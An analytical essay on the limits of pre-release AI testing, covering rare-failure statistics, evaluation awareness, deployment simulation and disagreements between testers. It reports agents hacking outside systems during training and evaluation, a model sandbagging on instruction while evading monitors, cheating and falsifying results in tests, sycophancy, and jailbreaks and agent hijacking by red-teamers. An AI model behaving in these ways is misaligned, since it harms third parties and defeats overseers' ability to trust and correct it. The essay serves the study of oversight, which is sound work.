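Cyberattacks are a central subject of official American testing, so adding more subjects would not have helped here. The problem was timing, because even a thorough review of a finished model shortly before its release cannot undo damage from a test that the developer ran weeks or months earlier.

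There were at least two other incidents like the Hugging Face attack. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), OpenAI apologised in September for accessing non-public data and adding files to a server, and admitted that it should have told the Australian authorities sooner. On 20 September, an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) reached a public chatbot although OpenAI meant it to work offline. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later, Mint reports.

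After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on tasks that involve tools. It said it would resume only once its internal testing environment was secure enough to contain the models and staff could monitor them in real time. Both conditions concern development inside the company, where no official tester was working.

METR made the general argument in January 2025, well before these incidents, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because the main risk is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still on the developer's computers. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals its developer never intended, even during training.

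Theft is especially hard to guard against with a release test, because someone can steal a model's weights whether or not the company ever releases the model. Closing public access or telling staff to stop using the model ends the risks from that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

METR still thinks pre-release testing is probably necessary. It also wants developers to test earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. When METR wrote this, the danger from the models themselves was largely a prediction. The incidents of 2026 partly support that prediction, since agents broke into other organisations' systems during development. However, the press accounts do not describe the worst behaviour on METR's list, such as agents sabotaging AI research or copying their own weights to outside computers.

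A test of the final checkpoint also doesn't show what earlier versions of the model did. Suppose a model begins to hide its mistakes halfway through training, and the developer notices and trains it to stop. That training may have removed the habit or taught the model to hide its mistakes better, and the finished model could give testers the same reassuring answers in either case. Testers would need earlier checkpoints and records of the training to judge which had happened.

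Some models never get a final check because the developer keeps them for its own research and has no release to seek approval for. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected ChatGPT users from its faults, but OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, so people inside the company would still be working with it.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme (covertly pursue aims that their developers did not intend), argues that outsiders should assess training runs for this reason. It accepts that a developer knows its own runs better than any outsider. But detecting scheming takes different skills from building a model, and acquiring them gives a company little competitive advantage. An external evaluator could develop these skills and use them at several companies. It could also read confidential records and publish only its conclusion. Apollo concedes that the plan depends on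 such assessments becoming normal across the industry, because one cooperative developer would not give an evaluator enough work. Apollo would have a professional interest in the arrangement, but its point about missing records holds whoever does the assessing.

UK AISI has also argued against relying on a single test date. It proposes testing during training whenever a model exceeds the best previous results on general benchmarks, and again after release when the developer makes a significant change, such as connecting the model to web search or allowing longer inputs. It would also retest when outsiders find new ways to get better performance from an existing model, even if the developer has changed nothing.

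### A flattering update and a faulty instruction

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreement. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

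OpenAI tested the update with automated evaluations and checks for serious safety risks. It also had experts talk to the model and ran a trial comparing it with the existing version on a small share of users. The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the new version. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against the unease of a few experts, and it decided to release the update.

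The update had reached all users by Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, people posted examples of the model praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good. It also said it would develop evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early and comment on them.

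An official test of GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 would have been almost a year old by the time of the update. If the American AI Security Act had been in force, the update might have needed a new review, depending on how the regulations defined a substantial modification. In that review, the NSA would have looked for cyber and weapons capabilities, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update changed those.

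A chatbot can also go wrong when nobody has changed the model. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to the code around the chatbot and said this code was independent of the underlying language model. The update, which was active for 16 hours, had given Grok unwanted instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct".

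Officials who tested the model without those instructions would have missed the fault, because the model was the same before, during and after it. To catch it, testers would have had to try the running product on that day.

### Who would test for what

| Failure | US official testing today | American AI Security Act (bill) | China's filing | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cyberattack or weapons capabilities | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes | No test of cyber skills | Yes |
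| Misleading users about its own work | Not in the published descriptions | Not among the listed capabilities | Only inaccurate answers, in services that need special reliability | Yes, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Acting beyond instructions | Not in the published descriptions | Not among the listed capabilities | No | Yes |
| Harm during training, testing or internal use | No | No, unless the harm happens to follow a review | No, because the filing concerns public services | Monitoring during the work |
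| Flattery after an update | No | Only a review of listed capabilities, if the update is a substantial modification | Not among the five groups of risks | OpenAI had no specific release test in April 2025 and then promised one |
| Changed instructions around the same model | No | Probably not | The assessment may predate the change | Only if they test the running product |

The last column describes what leading companies have done or promised. A smaller developer may do less.

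### Which gaps could a wider law close?

Supporters of licensing could reply that Congress just needs to write a better licence, one that covers more dangers, starts earlier and requires a new review after each change. They are largely right about covering more dangers. British officials have already measured overstepping in cyber tasks, and a legislature could order similar tests for agents that handle email or payments. Someone would have to decide how much overstepping is too much. OpenAI must have decided this for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not tell the public what limit it set.

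Lawmakers may not want a list that long, and Anthropic's draft bill would create a much narrower power. It would require large developers to test for serious risks, but the government could block a model's release only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. An agent that lies about which files it deleted would almost never meet that standard.

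If an American agency limited how much a chatbot may flatter its users, it would come close to regulating what the chatbot says, as China's standard openly does. A legislature could reasonably leave flattery to developers and their customers, but then government tests wouldn't cover it.

A law can also cover the period before release, but it would have to regulate development as well as the finished product. Several American proposals partly do this. Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, released an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act. Like state laws, it covers decisions about internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The emergency power in their later Frontier Act would also apply to development. Florida's attorney general has instead asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards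 approved by a third party.

Other proposals would have developers report what goes wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would give developers seven days to report certain behaviour, including attempts to deceive evaluators or operators, evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems. The Frontier Act would also require developers to report some incidents even if no one has been harmed yet. According to a forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, these include loss of control, which the post takes to cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident even if the agents had damaged nothing. The post's list also includes deception that a model uses to undermine its developer's controls, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it, so much of what OpenAI found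 in GPT-6.1 Astra might never have reached the government.

These duties depend on definitions that officials can take years to agree on. Khan points out that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Reports also arrive after the event. To stop an agent during a training run, someone has to be watching, with access to the logs and the authority to end the run. Congress could give an inspector that role, but it would be closer to continuous supervision than to a test before release.

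The government's limited access is a problem after release too. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI receives far more of these conversations, ratings and complaints than any agency does. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford University has urged lawmakers to combine early checks with reports of harmful events, so that the government and the public can keep learning about the technology. This would inform officials sooner, but still only after a fault had reached some users.

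Changes made after a government test are the hardest gap to close by law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with some of them by counting later fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and other substantial modifications towards the computing threshold that brings a model under the law. But xAI could change Grok's instructions without any training. A stricter law could require a new review after every change, however small, but this would cause long delays. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and five 30-day reviews would have taken 150 days. The rule would also have required a review of the first fix for the flattering version of GPT-4o, a new system prompt that OpenAI put in place on a Sunday night.

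## Why can a model pass its tests and still fail in use?

Testers can miss a danger even when they look for it in the same version of the model that users will get. The failure may be too rare to turn up in a few thousand attempts, or the model may behave better in a test than it does with real users. Governments and developers both face these problems, but developers can partly address them because they have records of how people use their models.

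### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation per million, and testers try 10,000 prompts. They have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.999999^10,000). If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the model, it will fail about 100 times a day. That volume is hypothetical, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the real use of language models at billions of queries a day.

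Testers can also use a test with no failures to put an upper bound on the true failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

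| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows, at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) remark in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate", and cite a 0.0 per cent result in the GPT-6 Astra system card as one example of current practice. Measuring a rare rate takes far more trials than spotting a single failure. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), testers would need about 10 million runs to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

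The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, that the graders recognise every failure, and that the test prompts resemble real use. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 questions reworded 100 times each, the test may provide little more evidence than 100 trials. The choice of prompts matters because failures tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model many versions of a school maths problem about juggling balls, and about 82 per cent of its errors were on versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test without that fraction would have missed most of the errors, however many other versions it included.

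Red-teamers usually depart from real use in the opposite way, by choosing prompts that are likely to cause trouble. If the model passes, that is stronger evidence that it resists those attacks, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Even a well-chosen prompt can mislead testers who try it only once, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), without any jailbreaks. When they took only the most probable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent. Users who keep pressing "retry" are also sampling repeatedly, though the leading commercial models may be more robust than these small ones.

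### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring the chance that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts looks safe in an ordinary test, but testers can still use its probability to learn about worse prompts they haven't tried.

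The method turns each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as failure becomes more likely. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

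For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of causing the failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in prompts has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third again, to about 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then cause the failure about once in 60 attempts.

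Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling and grading thousands of full replies. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the highest probability was 0.05.

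An estimate within a factor of ten is accurate enough for a developer to know whether to expect one failure a week or thousands. However, these experiments extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, and going from 10,000 test prompts to 100 million conversations requires a factor of 10,000. The test and "deployment" queries also came from the same source, so the experiments did not examine what happens when real users' requests differ from the test queries.

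*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. This can happen when real use includes a type of prompt too rare to appear in the test, because the forecast then reflects only the other types. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This worked in language models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

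Another approach is to make the failure more common, count it, and correct for the change. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version and sampled answers from it. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 100 times more likely to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

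Reichherzer and colleagues take a model before and after safety training and partly reverse the training's effect until failures are frequent enough to measure. They estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 using up to about 1,000 graded answers and a scan that needs no grading. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The weighting approach can give badly wrong estimates when failures take several forms and the altered model produces only some of them.

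The second method requires both versions of the model and the probabilities each assigns to every possible next word. A developer has these for its own models, but a government tester would have to ask for them or ask the developer to run the calculation.

### When a model recognises the test

All these estimates assume that a model treats a test prompt as it would treat the same request from a customer. But models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark co-written by UK AISI staff, tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. On a 2025 benchmark with different transcripts, models had scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95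 on agent tasks.

These scores show what models can do when asked directly, and a model might never consider whether it is being tested in normal work. But some models raise the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests, and Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of six open-weight models.

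Ordinary tests can differ so much from real use that a model can tell them apart. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from evaluations. It classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to be how it recognised most of the tests. References to being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning 26.8 per cent of the time in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use.

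It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites research that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. The findings are compatible if the effect differs between models and tests, and a study of models' remarks can't settle how awareness they don't express affects them. At least one external evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

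If a model behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation, a larger test made of recognisable prompts will measure its behaviour under testing more precisely without showing how it behaves in use. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it would in use, because it may take risks that it treats as having no consequences. The British testers raised this possibility about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.

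A model's awareness of being tested affects some results more than others. A model that completes a difficult cyberattack in a test has the skill whether or not it recognised the test, but a clean result on an honesty test is much weaker evidence if the model could easily tell it was being checked. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is, which would let readers judge how much weight to give a clean result.

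### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make a test harder for a model to recognise, and closer to real use, by building it from past conversations with users. In OpenAI's version, called Deployment Simulation, the company takes recent conversations, removes the older model's final reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then look for unwanted behaviour in the new replies, and OpenAI uses its frequency as the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

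The simulation largely removed the signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of simulated conversations as evaluations, and almost the same percentage of real ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They first tested whether the simulation could predict if a type of harmful content would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's conventional tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

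Such comparisons between old and new versions need large samples. In real use, extremist content rose from 0.8 replies per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Random samples of 10,000 of each model's conversations would contain an average of 0.08 such replies from the old model and 0.46 from the new one, so there would probably be none from either. The simulation predicted a rise, but only to 1.3.

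The simulation's forecasts of exact rates were more mixed. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but overall they were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2, and they were closer in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, the simulation was more accurate in 8. Forecasts are most useful in those categories, but a developer can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

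The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which better engineering could reduce. However, an automated search of the simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

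OpenAI's researchers ran the study and used the company's own graders. They finalized the new forecasts before looking at the real results, which guards against fitting the forecasts to the outcome. But they had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, so the study was not done entirely in advance.

Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and online services that may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 sessions of its employees working with Codex. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code and other aids, an automated judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often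 as if it had guessed.

Samples of real conversations can also miss failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Old conversations also can't show how people will use a tool that didn't exist at the time.

Privacy rules narrow the sample further. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and automated systems first removed identifying details. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Its rates are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves inside a bank's software or when someone uploads a medical report.

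### Gradual release as a test

A developer can also give the new model to a small share of users first and watch for failures. If 1 per cent of 100 million daily conversations went to the new model, it would handle 1 million a day. A one-in-a-million failure would then have about a 63 per cent chance of occurring on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within three days. This method requires no simulated environment, and users bring problems that no tester thought of.

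However, a trial with real users helps only if someone notices the failure. OpenAI tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. The trial measured whether those users preferred the new model, and they did, partly because it flattered them. A developer needs to decide in advance which results would make it stop the release. It should also compare the new and old models over the same days, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a news event or school holiday for a change in the model.

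The first users may not be typical either. Security companies with early access will learn a lot about a model's cyber skills but very little about how it talks to a lonely teenager. A wider trial is more representative, but it exposes members of the public to risk. That risk is easier to justify when the developer can reverse the fault, such as an irritating tone, than when a single failure could be catastrophic.

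Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities as use grows. If the highest ones approached a dangerous level, the developer could pause the expansion before the failure occurred.

### What could a government tester do with the same data?

Governments and independent researchers generally can't see private logs, but they could start their testing with public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), an OpenAI team tested this option with WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to make public in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024.

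Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time. When the grader couldn't see the models' reasoning, which companies usually hide from outsiders, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 rather than 2.5, although that difference could be due to chance. An agency could run the same conversations through several companies' models and get a rough comparison that no single developer can offer. However, the WildChat conversations are getting old, and the researchers checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT.

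Officials could run a better test if they had access to private logs. They could choose their own categories, use secret criteria for recognising dangerous requests, and compare each company's forecast with what happened after release. But this could give a government access to millions of people's conversations about their health, politics and work. The developer could instead run the agency's graders on its own computers and return only the totals. This would be less intrusive, but the agency would need a way to check that the company had sampled fairly.

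Even full access would help more with some risks than with others. None of the 20 categories in OpenAI's study deals specifically with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the main subjects of official American testing. Serious attempts at either are probably so rare in ordinary conversations that officials would still need to write tests for them. Replayed conversations are better suited to finding common faults, such as invented facts and false claims about completed work, which American agencies do not currently say they test for.

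## What do developers' own tests miss?

A developer's tests are easiest to judge when someone else has tested the same product. Few outsiders get enough access to do that, but the British and American testing institutes have published several such results since 2025. The institutes found serious faults that the developers' own tests had missed, and they also made serious mistakes.

### GPT-6 Astra: two testers, opposite answers

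When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its own tests suggested that the model respected limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI set extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier answer in a nearby system that was off limits. Sol attacked that system in more than half of its runs, and Astra never did.

UK AISI's simulated attacks gave the opposite result, with rates of 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol. The figures come from *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios in which an agent had already failed at a difficult security challenge and seemed to have internet access by accident, and ran each one five times. Other AI models played the computers, websites and software developers that the agent dealt with, so its attacks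 reached no real targets. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, were turned off.

The researchers wanted scenarios that would provoke such attacks, so the 29.2 per cent figure does not predict the rate of attacks in ordinary use. The figure may be too low even for those scenarios, because some runs reached their limit before the model could finish.

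Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It asked at least once in 82 per cent of runs in the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing. An automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. When the researchers clarified the instructions by adding that anything not listed was out of scope, the most severe attacks in these scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

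Two other outside testers, Apollo Research and Gray Swan, got results that favoured Astra, as OpenAI had. The AISI figures below come from Souly and colleagues, and the rest come from OpenAI's system card.

| Test (lower is better) | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a forbidden system during a hacking problem | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
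| Worked around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Followed hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that each organisation tested for the kind of accident it had just had. OpenAI wrote its hacking test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI wrote its own after a Claude model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during an AISI evaluation. Astra left the planted systems alone, but it did not leave strangers' software alone on a simulated internet. OpenAI had warned that its result of zero covered only two planted services and was limited evidence about other tasks.

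OpenAI knew about the behaviour when it released Astra because AISI had already found it. The system card reported results from an earlier version of AISI's test, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). AISI then made the simulation more realistic and published the higher figure on 28 September. If Astra had attacked only because the first simulation was unconvincing, a more realistic one should have lowered the rate. This evidence is suggestive at most, because Astra still often remarked that its surroundings might be fake, and AISI cannot say how much that explains the gap between the models.

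### Attacks made for one product

In July 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could act on websites for its user, and later red-teamed the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

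CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. OpenAI reports that CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A team that examined only the software, or only the model's behaviour, could easily have missed this attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws after CAISI reported them, but the product was already in use.

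Other red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent led to changes that improved some defences more than others. VentureBeat reports that the agent's score for ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages rose from 82 to 95 per cent, while its score for resisting active data theft rose from 58 to 67 per cent.

A developer can also overestimate its progress if it tests a new model with old attacks, because real attackers would adapt to the new model. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. But attacks succeeded far more often when testers developed them specifically for the upgraded model, according to NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI.

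OpenAI's figure of 99.79 per cent resistance to hidden instructions is hard to interpret for the same reason. If each attempt has a 0.21 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan estimated 8.5 per cent, probably because it chose different attacks.

British testers have had similar success against other companies' safeguards. By December 2025, they had got round the protections of every system they had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

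### What classified knowledge adds

Suppose a government tester wants to know whether a model could help a hostile state overcome a particular obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. Someone has to choose the obstacle, write the question and recognise a correct answer, but the real solution may be secret. A grader without clearance could dismiss a dangerous answer as nonsense, or raise the alarm over a fluent answer that would never work.

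Intelligence agencies may also know what a particular group can do and what it lacks, so they can test whether a model supplies what is missing. In cybersecurity, they can compare a model's attacks with unpublished methods that intruders have used.

The public can rarely check how much this improves a test, because the results of classified tests are usually classified too. The closest published example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A developer could also hire a security firm, but would have a harder time getting a national agency's knowledge of attacks on real networks.

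In results published in December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated network in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's government experts had built a demanding test but wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would take control of the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network lacked some defences that a real company might have, including security staff who could respond to an attack.

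Even without secrets, a public institute can run the same test on unreleased models from competing developers, who wouldn't normally let each other test those models.

### Scores that depend on the rules

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain a careful outside test can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Sol's ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the estimate, even though the model might have completed some of the tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. If a safety framework set a limit of 40 hours, Sol could fall well below or far above it, depending on the scoring rule.

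Every model that AISI tested also tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity evaluations, and Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts as cheating any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal. A developer that looks only at the final score could mistake rule-breaking for skill.

A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI found that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to succeed, so a tester who stopped each run after a day would have recorded a failure at least half the time.

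A capable model could lower its own score on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do this and hide it, then checked whether automated monitors could tell from the model's reasoning. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the monitors caught less than 11 per cent of cases on one benchmark and none on another. OpenAI acknowledged that if Astra tried this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI had ordered the deception, so the result shows that Astra can do this but not that it does so unprompted.

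### Tests that reached real targets

An error in the test environment is more dangerous when a model's safeguards are off. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration error had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs (The Next Web, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*), a rate of about one for every 47,000 runs.

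Similar incidents have been reported at developers besides Anthropic. Souly and colleagues cite an August Reuters report, based on reporting by The Information, that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Google also disclosed a misconfigured evaluation in 2026.

UK AISI reported a much higher rate in a single evaluation, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but OpenAI says AISI informed it on 3 August, nine days after the evaluation began. A second independent tester reported similar behaviour by the companies' models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

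AISI had chosen to run the agents with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers off. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The criticism is fair, since a public body has no more right than a company to expose strangers to such a test.

AISI's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that the model called the people it was attacking "personas", and examines whether it attacked because it took real people for simulated ones. This possibility also matters for the Astra results, because a model that attacks only simulated targets is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell which targets are simulated.

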